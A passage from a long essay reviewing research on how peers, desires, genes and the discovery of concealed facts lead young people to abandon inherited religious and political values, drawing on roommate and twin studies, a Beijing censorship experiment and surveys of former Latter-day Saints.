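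*Parents, Peers and Political Participation* (2025) is the newest of these studies and compares the influence of roommates and parents on voting. Gomez and Pietryka used public records to see who voted among first-year students at Florida State University in 2016. They studied 225 pairs of randomly assigned roommates and also looked up how often the students' parents had voted between 2008 and 2014.

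| Student turnout | Roommate abstained in 2016 | Roommate voted in 2016 | Parents never voted | Parents always voted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 61% | 73% | 64% | 73% |
| 2018 | 53% | 64% | 55% | 65% |
| 2020 | 68% | just over 70% | 68% | just over 70% |

In November 2016, a roommate's vote predicted a student's vote at least as well as the parents' votes did, even though the students had known their roommates for about three months and their parents for about eighteen years. Roommates mattered more for women and parents mattered more for men, which is a reason to be cautious about generalising from Bennington.

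The raw gaps exaggerate roommates' influence, because students in the same hall share things like the distance to a polling station. To allow for this, Gomez and Pietryka compared real roommates with pairs reshuffled 10,000 times among students of the same sex, hall and room type. Real roommates matched 3 percentage points more often than shuffled ones in 2016, which could easily be luck, and 5 points more often in 2018, which is less likely to be luck. The parental gap isn't purely causal either, since richer families vote more for reasons that have little to do with upbringing.

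A roommate's influence is close to an orthogonal pressure, because the housing office doesn't know whether a student's parents raised her openly or covertly. It may not be completely orthogonal, since a student from a covert home could be easier to sway, and a roommate might be the person who reacts with shock to what her parents did. Peers sometimes help a person discover concealed training, and a measured peer effect includes that help. None of these researchers recorded how open the parents had been, so we can't say how often this happens.

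### Friends and religion at school

Teenagers choose their own friends, so researchers who study religion in schools mostly rely on models of friendship networks. They ask every pupil in a school to name their friends and describe their religion, and repeat the survey later. The model treats the time between surveys as a long series of small decisions. At each one, a pupil picked at random can add or drop a friend, or move one step on a scale such as church attendance. The researchers then estimate how strong selection (befriending similar people) and influence (becoming more like one's friends) must be to best reproduce the changes they observed.

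Cheadle and Schwadel (2012) applied such models to seven small American schools. They examined seven aspects of religion separately, including affiliation, prayer, attendance and how important religion was to the pupil, and found both selection and influence for each.

Adams, Schaefer and Ettekal (2020), in *Crafting Mosaics*, argued that teenagers respond to a friend's religious character as a whole rather than to a single habit. They sorted pupils in two larger schools into non-religious, moderately religious and highly religious types, based on religious attendance, prayer and how important religion was to them. Each additional friend of a given type raised a pupil's odds of adopting that type by 30% in one school and 139% in the other. They found no sign that pupils chose friends by type.

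Suppose that a pupil who is reconsidering her religion has a 20% chance of settling on the non-religious type. At these odds, three additional non-religious friends would raise that chance to about 35% in the first school and about 77% in the second. A single figure for the influence of friends would be misleading, both because the schools differ so widely and because the disagreement about selection suggests that the answer depends on how researchers measure religion. The models also can't fully rule out unrecorded shared causes, such as a popular youth pastor.

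A German study, *Effects of Friendship Influence and Normative Pressure on Adolescent Attitudes and Behaviors* (Zingora and Flache, 2025), separates the influence of friends from that of wider group norms. It analysed three surveys of 2,838 pupils who were 11 to 14 years old at the start, and measured religiosity as attendance at a place of worship, on a five-point scale. The estimated influence of friends was about 2.5 in the model's units. Dividing this by four (one less than the number of points on the scale) and taking the exponential gives odds of e^(2.5/4) ≈ 1.87. So if all of a pupil's friends attend more often than she does, she is 1.87 times as likely to move up a point as to stay put at any given step in the model. The corresponding figure for classmates of the same ethnicity, whether or not they were friends, was 1.26.

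In one result, pupils instead moved away from the average attendance of their own sex. The effect weakened in year groups where attendance was more common. Zingora and Flache suggest that some teenagers want to stand out, or that small religious groups within a school became more devout while the majority did not.

Chance differences between year groups provide a check on peer influence that doesn't depend on friendship models. For example, a school's Catholic girls may happen to be more devout one year than the next. Fruehwirth, Iyer and Zhang (2016) used such differences in *Religion and Depression in Adolescence* because they needed a source of chance variation in teenagers' religiosity. Pupils were more religious when schoolmates of the same year, race, sex and denomination were more religious, even when the researchers excluded the friends that pupils had named. The sample included only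 teenagers who belonged to a Christian denomination, so the result concerns how devout they were, not whether they left their religion.

Peers also reinforce an upbringing when they share it. In the more religious of the two schools in *Crafting Mosaics*, where friends had the stronger effect, 79% of pupils were highly religious, so most friends there would have supported the parents' influence. Peers can lead many young people to reject their upbringing only where peer norms differ from those of the home. Equally strong peer influence could therefore raise or lower a town's church attendance, depending on the peers' norms.

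### How a norm becomes a value

Voting and churchgoing are behaviors, which people can change without changing their minds. Ruth might skip church at university to avoid looking odd, but still pray in her room and attend church whenever she visits her parents. Her inherited value has changed only if she would now judge the matter differently even without her friends around.

Outward conformity can lead to a real change in belief in several ways. The simplest is that a person takes other people's views as evidence. If a dozen friends whom Ruth admires think that the church is wrong about homosexuality, she has some reason to think again, and she will probably hear their arguments as well. Her behavior can also change before her beliefs do. Once she stops going to church, she no longer hears the sermons or sees the people who made the faith seem obvious. She may then explain her own behavior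 by concluding that religion can't have mattered much to her. The psychologist Daryl Bem argued that people often work out their attitudes in this way, by observing what they do. Newcomb's reference groups suggest another way, in which a student wants to be like her new friends and so adopts their standards.

The evidence that peers change young people's values is weaker than the evidence that they change conduct. In Baylor University's *Getting Pious with a Little Help From Our Friends*, the sociologist Samuel Stroope reports that friendships within a congregation affect religious behavior more than beliefs, and notes that friends can see behavior, whereas "beliefs are harder to monitor." In American schools, the wish for social status seems to change only public religious activity, but a school's general religious climate also affects private devotion, so a norm can influence what teenagers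 do even when nobody is there to approve.

Zingora and Flache found that prejudice, which is an attitude, also spread among pupils. Pupils grew more hostile to other ethnic and religious groups when their friends, or classmates of their own ethnicity, were more hostile. Friends of the same ethnicity had no more effect than other classmates of that ethnicity, which suggests a group norm more than personal persuasion. But pupils reported their own attitudes, and some may have reported what they thought people like them were supposed to feel.

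The best sign that a person's values have changed is that the new values last after the person leaves the group. The Bennington study provides stronger evidence of this than any of the roommate studies, but even its result is less clear because the women later chose husbands and friends who may have reinforced their views.

### Harris's theory and its critics

Judith Rich Harris, a textbook writer without an academic post, argued in a 1995 *Psychological Review* article and in her book *The Nurture Assumption* (1998) that peer groups shape adult personality, and that parents have little lasting effect on it beyond the genes they pass on. In her account, children learn separately how to behave at home and how to behave outside it, and they carry the outside behavior into adult life. Outside the home, they form groups with others like themselves, adopt the group's norms, and exaggerate whatever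 sets it apart from other groups.

Her favorite example was language: the children of immigrants end up speaking like their schoolmates, without their parents' accent, however much they talk at home. She also relied on studies showing that, once genes are accounted for, siblings who grow up in the same home are hardly more alike in personality than strangers, whereas they should be more alike if parenting styles mattered much.

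Critics objected that Harris had rejected more than her evidence justified. In 2000 the developmental psychologist Deborah Vandell argued that Harris gave too much weight to peer groups and too little to siblings, teachers and individual friends. In the same year, Collins, Maccoby and colleagues pointed to experiments in which researchers trained parents to behave differently and their children's behavior changed as a result. Correlations between siblings can't override that kind of evidence. Parents also help to decide who their children's peers are, through the neighborhood they live in and the school they pick. Harris accepted this and thought it was one of the more useful things parents could do. When Ruth's parents recruited her cousin, they were covertly using peer influence to raise her.

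Harris's best evidence concerns accents and personality, so it offers weaker support for claims about inherited values. Peer groups enforce norms about the things they care about. Most schoolchildren care how a classmate talks, but in many schools they care little about whether she is Lutheran. Under Harris's theory, parents can therefore still have considerable influence over a child's religion or political party, at least until the child joins a group that has views on it.

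### Twins before and after they leave home

Twin studies offer a way to estimate how much room that is. Identical twins share all their genes, and fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Suppose that both kinds of twins share their surroundings to the same degree. Then the correlation between identical twins on some trait, r(MZ), reflects all of the genetic influence plus the shared environment, while the correlation between fraternal twins, r(DZ), reflects half of the genetic influence plus the shared environment. *Ace in the hole* sets out the equations that follow:

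- Genes: A = 2 × (r(MZ) − r(DZ))
- Shared environment: C = 2 × r(DZ) − r(MZ)
- Everything else: E = 1 − r(MZ)

If identical twins correlate at 0.7 and fraternal twins at 0.5, genes account for 40% of the variation, the shared environment for 30%, and everything else, including measurement error, for the remaining 30%.

None of the three terms measures peer influence separately. Friends that both twins have count as shared environment, along with the parents, while friends that only one twin has count under "everything else". If genes lead identical twins to choose similar friends, the influence of those friends counts as genetic, even if the friends did the persuading. The method also divides up only the differences between people, so it misses a change that affects everyone equally. If every Bennington student had moved the same distance to the left, any twins among them would have stayed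 as alike as before.

A common criticism of twin studies is that people treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins, which would make genes look more important than they are. Smith, Alford and colleagues (2012) tested such purely environmental explanations for political views and found little support for them, although several of these researchers had produced the original genetic estimates. Spouses also tend to share their politics, so fraternal twins may have more than half of the relevant genes in common. This would lead researchers to underestimate genetic influence and attribute some of it to the shared environment.

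With those cautions, twin studies suggest that parents matter a good deal for some political loyalties. *Are Political Orientations Genetically Transmitted?* (Alford, Funk and Hibbing, 2005) compared identical and fraternal twins in a large American sample. According to *Twins and politics*, it attributed 41% of the variation in party affiliation to the shared environment, far above the near-zero figures that Harris cited for personality. For how strongly people support their party, *Twins and politics* attributes 46% of the variation to genes and almost none to the shared environment. Family therefore seems to influence which party people support much more than how strongly they support it.

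Studies that follow families also suggest that much of an upbringing lasts. M. Kent Jennings and Richard Niemi interviewed American high-school seniors and their parents in 1965 and again eight years later, and found that the young people's political attitudes had changed little. In Pew's survey, 82% of children raised in the most devout homes kept their family's religion. If peers routinely overrode an upbringing, less of it should survive years of school, work and friendship. It may survive partly because many people stay among others who share it.

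*Genetic and environmental transmission of political attitudes over a life time* (Hatemi, Funk and colleagues, 2009) examines what happens to political attitudes when young people leave home. It combines surveys that followed twins through childhood and adolescence with data on adult twins. The study found no genetic influence on political attitudes before adulthood. The influence of the shared environment, which includes what parents teach, grew markedly between the ages of 9 and 17. A sizeable genetic influence appeared among twins in their early twenties who had left their parents' home, and it remained stable through adult life.

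This suggests that living at home had kept some attitudes in place, and that they loosened when the young people moved out. Some ordinary consequence of independence is a more likely explanation than so many of them discovering a manipulation in the same few years. The pattern is weaker evidence for peer influence in particular. The adults were not the same people as the children, and those who leave home early may differ from those who stay. A later twin study, described in PsyPost's *Twin study sheds light on what influences shifts in political ideology*, followed people for ten years and found that changes in ideology came mainly from the environment, while both genes and environment helped keep views stable.

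The two findings are compatible if young adults with different temperaments seek out different surroundings once they are free to, and those surroundings then change their minds. Genes presumably influence opinions about matters like taxation indirectly, through what a person enjoys, fears or finds hard to bear, and while a seventeen-year-old lives with her parents, they can keep much of that from affecting how she lives.

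## Measuring the influence of conflicting desires

When young people leave home, they can act on wishes their parents used to restrain. If such a wish conflicts with an inherited value, either may give way, and a person can lose the value without anyone showing her it was wrong.

Suppose Ruth's church teaches that couples must not live together before they marry. At twenty-three she accepts this, but she wants to live with her boyfriend, Daniel, and moves in with him. Every day she now does something she thinks is wrong. The psychologist Leon Festinger called this kind of discomfort cognitive dissonance, and argued that people try to reduce it. Ruth could move out, marry Daniel or put up with the guilt, but it may be easier to decide that God doesn't mind. If she does, she will have given up the rule because it was uncomfortable to believe it while living with Daniel, and not because she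 heard an argument against it or learned a new fact about it.

Many people break a rule of their religion without leaving it. PsyPost's *Frequent church attendance strongly predicts whether a woman will marry before having a child* describes research in which more than 90% of highly religious women said they had had sex before marriage. Since nearly everyone breaks this rule, we can learn little about who will leave from who has broken it. Living together before marriage may be harder to combine with churchgoing, because the rest of the congregation can see it.

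### Religious decline in early adulthood

In *Losing my religion* (2007), Uecker, Regnerus and Vaaler examined whether behavior of this kind goes with a loss of religion. They used Add Health, a survey that followed more than 10,000 Americans from adolescence in 1994–95 to young adulthood in 2001–02. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *College graduates less likely to abandon religion, research shows* (2007), 70% attended services less often than they had as adolescents. Only about a fifth said religion had become less important to them, and about a sixth had given up their religion.

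So most of those who attended less had not come to value religion less. Even if everyone who came to value religion less also attended less, they would make up only two in seven of those who attended less. In Christianity Today's interview *Why College Doesn't Turn Kids Secular* (2007), Mark Regnerus said that most students set their faith aside during college and return to it later. The survey ended too early to show how many do.

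Cohabitation, sex outside marriage, drug use and drinking were all associated with greater religious decline, especially in attendance, while marriage was associated with less. *Let's Try This From a Different Angle* (2015), a blog post on the paper's statistical results, reports that cohabitation, frequent sex outside marriage and marijuana use were each linked to both lower attendance and a higher chance of leaving the religion, while alcohol use was less strongly linked to them. Frequent sex outside marriage was also linked to religion becoming less important to people, which is closer to losing a value than missing church is.

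Adolescents who had smoked marijuana were more than twice as likely to leave their religion as those who had not. For people who had smoked it since adolescence, the odds of leaving were nearly 50% higher. If 15% of non-smokers left, for example, 50% higher odds would mean that about 21% of smokers left.

The marijuana result doesn't quite fit the idea that people leave because their religion forbids what they want, since most churches say much more about sex than about marijuana. The link may come from the friends people smoke with, or from a taste for risk that makes them keener to smoke and less willing to attend church.

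Religious decline was less common among people who had gone to college, which the researchers had not expected. The Washington Times (2007) reported that religious attendance fell among 59% of people with at least a bachelor's degree and 76.2% of those who had not gone to college. In a passage reprinted by Econlib (2015), Uecker and his co-authors state that 86% of college students kept their religious affiliation. They suggest that many students learn what will be on the exam and never connect it with their faith, and that devout students arrive expecting hostility and find support in campus religious groups.

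Regnerus concluded that the freedoms of young adulthood weaken religion, and that higher education does not. But college students have plenty of freedom too. To explain why young people who skip college leave religion more often, he described them as more troubled, more likely to come from broken families and more likely to struggle with drugs. If he is right, some of the link between behavior and leaving religion probably comes from troubles that cause both.

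The researchers also raised the possibility, in a conclusion quoted in Mere Orthodoxy's *Keeping the Faith* (2007), that education, family formation and behavior together account for little of the decline. They suggested instead that many parents never really taught their religion, so their children left it behind when they left home. This fits Pew's finding that children from the least religious homes are the most likely to leave their religion. A desire to sleep late on Sundays might be enough to make someone with so weak an attachment stop going to church.

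### Whether belief fades first

People who have stopped believing that God forbids cohabitation have one less reason not to cohabit, so the same associations would appear if belief faded first and behavior followed. Two surveys several years apart can't show which changed first. A man who prayed every night in 1995 and was living with his girlfriend in 2001 could have stopped praying before he met her or after they moved in together.

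Regnerus himself thought that most of the causes of religious decline are in place well before college. The sociologist Arland Thornton and two colleagues studied young people in the Detroit area and concluded in 1992 that religious involvement and cohabitation affect each other. Children who were less active in their religion were more likely to cohabit later, and cohabiting made people less religious. Timing alone doesn't help much to identify the cause either. According to Brigham Young University's *Tides of Religion* (2025), people change religion most in late adolescence and early adulthood, but that is also when they leave home, find partners and make new friends.

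The order matters for the claim about concealed training. If Ruth's desire came first and led her to drop the rule, a discovery about her parents would explain little of why she dropped it. If her belief faded first, such a discovery could have weakened it.

The order in which people drop teachings would help show whether conflicting desires are driving the change. If they are, a person should first reject the teaching that condemns what she does, and may go on believing in the resurrection for years. If she has instead lost trust in the people who raised her, she has reason to doubt everything they taught her at once. People who cite their religion's teachings on homosexuality as a reason for leaving fit the first pattern better, though PRRI did not ask in what order their beliefs had changed.

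### Parental praise and inner reward

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has a more general explanation of why an upbringing loses its influence. In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL* (2023), he describes people as learning by reinforcement, meaning they come to repeat the thoughts and actions their brains reward. The reward comes from an innate brain system, and this system differs from person to person partly for genetic reasons.

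People don't have to plan for this reward or even know about it. On Byrnes's view, to predict whether Carol will take cocaine, we should ask whether the thought of taking it appeals to her when it occurs to her. Whether she expects the drug to bring her pleasure later is a separate question.

Parents can offer rewards of their own, such as praise, but Byrnes thinks they are at an extraordinary disadvantage. He compares praise with the satisfaction that a child may get from simply thinking a defiant thought:

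| | Satisfaction from a defiant thought | Praise from a parent |
|---|---|---|
| What earns it | Exactly that thought | Whatever the parent notices, so a child who misbehaves unseen may get it too |
| Does the child enjoy it? | Always | Sometimes, but it can be unpleasant |
| How often it comes | Perhaps 3,000 times a day | A few times a day |

The parents' main problem is that they can't see their child's thoughts. Ruth's mother may praise her for sitting quietly through a service that Ruth spent wishing she were somewhere else. Ruth then learns how to behave around her mother, but not necessarily to value the service. Parents also can't choose what their child's brain will find rewarding, but developers can make that choice for an AI system.

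The figure of 3,000 is an illustration, and Byrnes says that science can't yet explain how a brain would come to reward defiance. But his argument works equally well for any forbidden thought that a child enjoys, not just defiance.

Life after childhood matters even more in Byrnes's account. People learn what suits them around their parents, then around their friends, and later as adults. As they move house, change jobs and fall in love, they try out many ways of living, at least briefly, which Byrnes calls "shaking the jar". They discover and keep patterns that feel natural to them, including some that childhood had hidden or made unattractive. This can happen without anyone refuting the old patterns or revealing how the parents instilled them.

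On the opposing view, people learn their patterns in childhood and then stick with them, as when punishment for stealing turns into a lifelong aversion to theft. Byrnes accepts that something like this happens with regional accents and some childhood phobias, but considers such cases exceptional. He gives three main reasons:

- In heritability studies, the effects of parenting style fade when children grow up.
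- Whole societies change their attitudes within a few decades, as Americans did on gay marriage.
- People can have very different personalities with their families and with their friends.

The second reason shows that adults can change, but Byrnes overstates the change when he writes that almost nobody in America now opposes gay marriage. Around three in ten still do. The third reason fits the opposing view nearly as well, because a woman of forty who acts like a sulky teenager again whenever she visits her parents has evidently kept the old pattern.

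A commenter under the post raised the deeper objection that children learn from the lives they happen to try, rather than searching for the most rewarding life available. There are far too many possible lives to try them all before they die. Parents influence where children start exploring, and the early steps may fix a person's sense of who she is as well as her language. Ruth may find out by thirty whether she likes living with Daniel but never learn whether she would have been happier as a Buddhist.

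Byrnes partly accepts this in a longer essay, *Heritability* (2025). He distinguishes ways of living that everybody thinks of, such as being dishonest or vain, from those a person could easily never come across. By adulthood, people have tried the obvious ones and know whether they like them. Parents can greatly influence whether their children take up the others just by making them familiar. A child raised in the small town of Churubusco, Indiana, is far more likely than other Americans to live there as an adult, even if nobody pressed her to stay. If this is right, people should abandon religious rules against obvious pleasures faster than the rest of their upbringing.

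He also grants that religious affiliation is an exception to the rule that parents have little lasting effect. People tend to keep the religion or political party they started with and find a place within it that suits them. His account may therefore better explain how strict a Catholic someone becomes than whether she stays one. The Add Health results roughly fit this pattern, since far more people cut back on church than left their religion.

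Desires are also hard to separate from the influence of peers. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes includes "Approval Reward" among human social instincts, alongside rewards such as eating when hungry. He argues elsewhere that children choose whom to admire, and that their admiration for their parents typically weakens through childhood and turns negative in puberty. If Ruth wants to live with Daniel partly because her friends think it's normal, she would not have left without both her desire and her friends' influence. A researcher who counted such departures under both causes would get shares adding up to more than 100%.

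### Genetic influence on religiousness at two ages

Twin studies provide some evidence on whether inherited dispositions matter more once people are free to act on them. Koenig, McGue and colleagues (2005), in *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Religiousness*, asked adult male twins how religious they were and how religious they had been while growing up. The sample comprised 169 identical and 104 fraternal pairs, with an average age of 33. Discover's *Heritability of religiosity* gives the main results:

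| | Growing up, as recalled | At the time of the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between identical twins | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Correlation between fraternal twins | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| Variation attributed to genes | 12% | 44% |
| Variation attributed to the shared environment | 56% | 18% |

The simple twin formulas would put the genetic influence at 20% and 40%, so the size of the increase depends on the statistical model. A bigger worry is that the childhood figures rely on memory. Two brothers describing the same household are likely to agree about how often everyone went to church, even if one of them hated it. This would make the shared environment look more important in childhood than it was.

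Taken at face value, the results fit Byrnes's account well, but they don't show that the dispositions involved are desires that religion forbids. Lewis and Bates (2013) connect religiosity with people's needs for community and for answers to existential questions. Those needs could lead someone to join a church as easily as a wish for freedom could lead them to leave, so genes may make some people more devout than their parents.

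Genes can also affect behavior without changing what anyone wants. Another commenter on Byrnes's post pointed out that someone whose genes make them small and weak has more reason to fear aggressive people, and may become anxious as a result. Similarly, two sisters may both want to break their church's rules, but the better-looking one may break more of them because she gets more invitations. Twin studies also can't explain a decline as widespread as the fall in attendance in Add Health.

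The results are also weaker evidence against the claim about concealed training than they may seem. If many twins found out their parents had deceived them, and inherited temperament determined who minded enough to leave, the resulting differences would show up as genetic in a twin study.

### Ruth and Daniel

According to The Washington Times, Uecker and his co-authors suggested that cohabiting couples are less religious because religions frown on cohabitation. Churches rarely hide this disapproval, so Ruth's case is convenient for testing whether a desire is an orthogonal pressure. Suppose that after she moves in with Daniel, people at church start giving her looks. She stops going, and a year later she no longer believes in the rule against cohabitation or in much else she learned there. Her parents had secretly arranged her friendship with her cousin, but she never found out.

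If her parents had told her about the cousin but otherwise raised her the same way, and she had still become a believer, she would have known the same rule, met Daniel and wanted to live with him. She would almost certainly have left, so by this test her desire was an orthogonal pressure.

The answer can change if the parents hid something related to the desire. Suppose they had lived together before their wedding and never told her. If she had known this at sixteen, she might have concluded that people can break the rule and stay in the church, as her parents had, and at twenty-three she might have kept attending despite the looks. In this version, the concealment contributed to her leaving, although she never discovered it and so could not have resented it. Her desire was not fully orthogonal, but her case doesn't support the claim that people reject their values because they discover manipulation.

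Ruth can't tell us for certain which version is true of her. Byrnes makes a similar point about people who say they are liberal because they rebelled against a conservative household. He thinks they should say "I don't know the counterfactual", meaning they don't know how they would have turned out in a different home.

Researchers could measure this influence better by comparing groups. Suppose that among young people from open homes, 20% of those who don't cohabit leave their religion, compared with 35% of those who do. If the figures for covert homes are the same, the desire to cohabit has the same effect in both and is orthogonal to concealment. If they are 20% and 50%, a covert upbringing doubles the effect of that desire, from 15 percentage points to 30, and researchers would need to ask those who left covert homes' religions whether they had discovered anything about their training.

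## Separating new facts from the discovery that they were hidden

The rival view's remaining explanation is new information. A young person learns something about the world, or about her religion, and can no longer believe what her parents taught her. Sometimes nobody hid the fact and she just hadn't come across it. But if the people who raised her hid it, she learns both the fact and that they kept it from her.

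In the earlier example, Ruth finds proof among her parents' letters that the founder of their church forged its central document. Suppose the letters also show that her parents have known about the forgery for twenty years. If she leaves the church, her reason may be the forgery or her parents' silence, and she may not be able to say which.

The silence could make her angry. Even if it doesn't, it could weaken her other beliefs, because she had been relying on her parents to tell her about any serious problem. Suppose that, ignoring their silence, she would put the chance of a second scandal in the church's past at 50%. Suppose she also thinks there is a 90% chance that her parents would have told her about it. Since they have never mentioned one, she should lower her estimate to about 9% (0.05 ÷ 0.55). Once she learns that they keep such things to themselves, their silence is no longer evidence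 against a second scandal, and her estimate should go back up to 50%, even though she has learned no new facts about one.

Concealment also means that people learn the facts when they are older. A child who hears at seven that the founder was a bit of a rogue may find this no stranger than the rest of the story, but someone who first hears it at twenty-four is shocked.

So a new fact is an orthogonal pressure only if Ruth would also have left after hearing it at home. Her case supports the claim about concealed training if she leaves out of anger or lost trust, but not if she leaves only because the news came late, since then she isn't reacting to having been deceived.

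### Uncensored internet in Beijing

The best experiment on giving people access to hidden facts took place in China, where the government blocks many foreign news sites. Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, recruited 1,807 undergraduates at two Beijing universities. They set aside 331 who already used software to get round the blocks, and randomly assigned the other 1,476 to four groups:

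| | No encouragement | Encouraged to read foreign news |
|---|---|---|
| Censored internet as usual | 185 | 328 |
| Free tool for bypassing censorship | 313 | 650 |

The free access lasted 18 months, with encouragement during the first four. For two months, students received newsletters about blocked news outlets and how their coverage of sensitive events often differed from that of Chinese outlets. Students then received four quizzes, each paying $2.50 for a correct answer, which they could find on the front page of the *New York Times*'s Chinese edition.

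Access alone had almost no effect. Only 55% of the students who got the tool without encouragement activated it, whereas 86% of those who won a video-streaming subscription activated theirs. Fewer than 5% of the tool's active users regularly read foreign news. The newsletters didn't help much either, but the quizzes did. Encouraged students who had activated the tool spent an average of 5.6 minutes a week on the *New York Times* site during the quizzes, and many kept reading after the payments stopped. When the free access ran out, about 23% of the encouraged group paid to renew it.

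Chen and Yang surveyed the students again at the end of the 18 months. Students who had received both the tool and the encouragement trusted the central government less than unexposed students did, by 1.58 points on a scale from 0 to 10, or 21.3%. They also rated its economic and political performance about 1.3 points lower. The share who planned on graduate school abroad was 13.5 percentage points higher than the 21.1% among unexposed students, but they were no more likely to take part in protests. Across all the outcomes, the median student in this group moved from the 47th percentile of the participants to the 55th.

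That is a substantial change for a few minutes of reading a week, but it is far from a complete rejection of what the students had grown up with. About 69% already did not completely trust the central government before the experiment started. The students' beliefs also did not always become more accurate. Their forecasts became too pessimistic about the Chinese stock market and too optimistic about American growth, so they seem to have absorbed some of the newspaper's outlook along with its facts.

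Little of this knowledge spread. If a student read foreign news and knew about a censored event, her roommate was on average 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a quiz question about it correctly. The effects on roommates' attitudes were mixed. Chen and Yang point out that people who haven't heard of an event don't know to ask about it, so the informed student has to raise the subject, which may feel risky.

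People may therefore fail to look for a fact even when it is inexpensive and easy to find. Yang, who grew up in China, concluded in the American Economic Association's *Breaching the Great Firewall* (2019) that "we need to tell people where to look." Concealment often requires only that the learner see no reason to check. Ruth could live for years near a library that has a critical history of her church and never borrow the book.

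The experiment also provides some evidence that news of concealment did little to change the students' minds without the hidden facts. Fewer than 1% said at the start that they were unaware of internet censorship, so nearly all of them already knew that the government hid things. The 328 students who received the encouragement without the tool learned more about what the government blocked but couldn't read it, and they were similar to the ordinary control group on almost every measure.

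But these students already knew about the censorship, so the result may not apply to someone like Ruth, who had trusted her parents completely. The students who did read foreign news also came to think that Chinese media were more heavily censored, so they learned the facts together with a clearer idea of what the government had kept from them. To separate the two effects, Chen and Yang would have needed another group to read the same stories in the Chinese press, with no sign that anyone had tried to suppress them.

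### Parents who teach their children to look

Most of the Beijing students didn't look for the hidden facts until someone paid them to. Some parents interest their children in politics enough that they don't need to be paid. Dinas (2013), in *Children with politically engaged parents are more likely to deviate*, argues that parents who talk a lot about politics pass on this interest along with their party. Their children start out more loyal to the party than other children are, but when they leave home they also pay more attention to politics, and so hear more of the other side's case.

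Dinas tested this on the panel of American families that Jennings and Niemi first interviewed in 1965, and confirmed it with other American and British data. Students from right-wing homes moved left at university more if politics mattered more in their families. The direction of the change depends on the surroundings. In the 1960s, when the civil rights movement was turning the American South away from the Democrats, the young Southerners who switched came mainly from politically engaged homes.

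This is compatible with a newsletter from the Survey Center on American Life (2024), which reports that people from politically united and active families are the most likely to share their parents' politics. Of those whose parents consistently voted Democratic, 62% are Democrats today. Suppose that 90 of 100 children from political homes share their parents' party at eighteen and 27 of them later leave it, while 70 of 100 children from other homes share it and 14 leave. Nearly twice as many children from political homes leave, but 63 still share their parents' party, compared with 56 from other homes.

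The political parents needn't have hidden anything, and many probably argued for their views openly at home. Their children's departures are therefore good examples of new information acting as an orthogonal pressure. A review by ICHER, a research centre on home education, suggests that parents who homeschool to shield their children from other views may be encouraging later rebellion. Dinas's argument doesn't support this, because it depends on parents making a child curious about politics. If parents kept all politics out of the house, including the other side's views, fewer of their children might reject their views.

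Religious parents can also pass on a habit that later leads their children to leave religion. For *Amazing Conversions* (1997), the Canadian social psychologists Bob Altemeyer and Bruce Hunsberger surveyed thousands of young adults to find a small number whose beliefs had ended up opposed to their upbringing, according to the bookseller Powell's description of the book. "Amazing apostates" had left religion despite a deeply religious background, and "amazing believers" had done the reverse. The researchers then collected these people's stories and had them complete a detailed questionnaire.

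According to a summary quoted in Vridar's *Are Apostates a Threat to Believers?* (2023), the apostates' upbringing had taught them that there is a truth and that they should seek it diligently, and the most honest of them applied this to the religion itself. If so, they kept one inherited value and used it to reject others.

Altemeyer and Hunsberger chose these people because they were rare, so the book can't show how often strict religious homes produce them. Pew's figures suggest that most children raised in such homes keep their parents' religion. The explanation also flatters the people who gave it, since people would rather have left a church out of honesty than boredom. It is still plausible, and if it is right, concealment is riskier for parents who teach honesty. Their child is more likely to look into things, and if she finds that they hid something, she will judge them by the standard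 they taught her.

### Latter-day Saints and their church's history

The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, often called the Mormon church, teaches members to care about truth and sends many of them on missions to persuade others, but for a long time its lessons left out awkward parts of its history. Its founder, Joseph Smith, said he had translated the Book of Mormon from ancient golden plates. Few members learned in Sunday school that he had worked by looking at a "seer stone" in a hat, that he had married about thirty women, or that the surviving papyrus behind another of his translations, the Book of Abraham, doesn't match his text.

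Members knew that the church was shaping their beliefs, but it hid one of its methods, which was to tell its history selectively. The missing parts were available in history books and later online, but as in Beijing, most people had no reason to look. *LDS Personal Faith Crisis* (2013), a report written for church leaders, describes how members found them by accident, for instance while searching Google to prepare a Sunday school lesson. Some had assumed that the comedy show *South Park* made up its account of Smith's translation, then found that much of it was more accurate than their lessons.

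That report used answers from an online survey that John Dehlin and others had already presented in *Understanding Mormon Disbelief* (2012). The 3,086 respondents had once believed that the church was the only true one but no longer did. Most had probably grown up in it, since those in their twenties had been active for a median of 22 years. 70% rated studying church history as a major factor in their disbelief, while only 4% gave that rating to wanting to do things the church considers sinful. They named an average of 15 major factors each, so very few had lost their belief over a single discovery.

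The list of causes included many historical facts, but respondents could not select never having been told about them. Yet when they explained their disbelief in their own words, by far the most common theme was frustration that the church had not been open about its history. One wrote that in some cases the hiding was "worse than the actual events themselves". Another said they would never have left if leaders had taught the truth about Smith from the beginning. In *LDS Personal Faith Crisis*, a member who had defended the church to colleagues, then found that the colleagues were right, felt betrayed because "my whole life I was never told". A man in his thirties complained that leaders didn't live up to the honesty they preached in church manuals. This is the reaction one would expect from Altemeyer and Hunsberger's apostates.

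These accounts are the clearest evidence so far that some people leave an upbringing partly because they feel deceived, but they are weak evidence of how many do. The researchers recruited through Mormon-themed blogs and social media, where people who had read a lot of church history were easier to find than people who had drifted away. *LDS Personal Faith Crisis* also defines a faith crisis as distress caused by discovering historical facts, so everyone it counts as having one has made such a discovery. It finds that a sense of betrayal often accompanies the loss of belief, but the loss of belief may cause the sense of betrayal.

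### Two surveys with different answers

Two later surveys reached a wider range of former members, and they seem to disagree. *Mormon leaders have trust issues* (Religion News Service, 2017) reports results from Jana Riess's Next Mormons Survey. Former members' third most common reason for leaving was that they did not trust church leaders to tell the truth about controversial or historical issues, and among millennials this tied for first. Riess had expected former members to name particular historical problems, but only 6.5% put seer stones among their top three reasons, and the question of whether the Book of Mormon is historical ranked ninth.

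In 2023, the B. H. Roberts Foundation surveyed 1,183 former members of the LDS church, recruiting them mostly through Facebook ads and postcards sent to random households in and around Utah. According to Religion News Service's *Who is leaving the LDS church?* (2024), their top three reasons for leaving were the history of Joseph Smith, the Book of Mormon and race issues.

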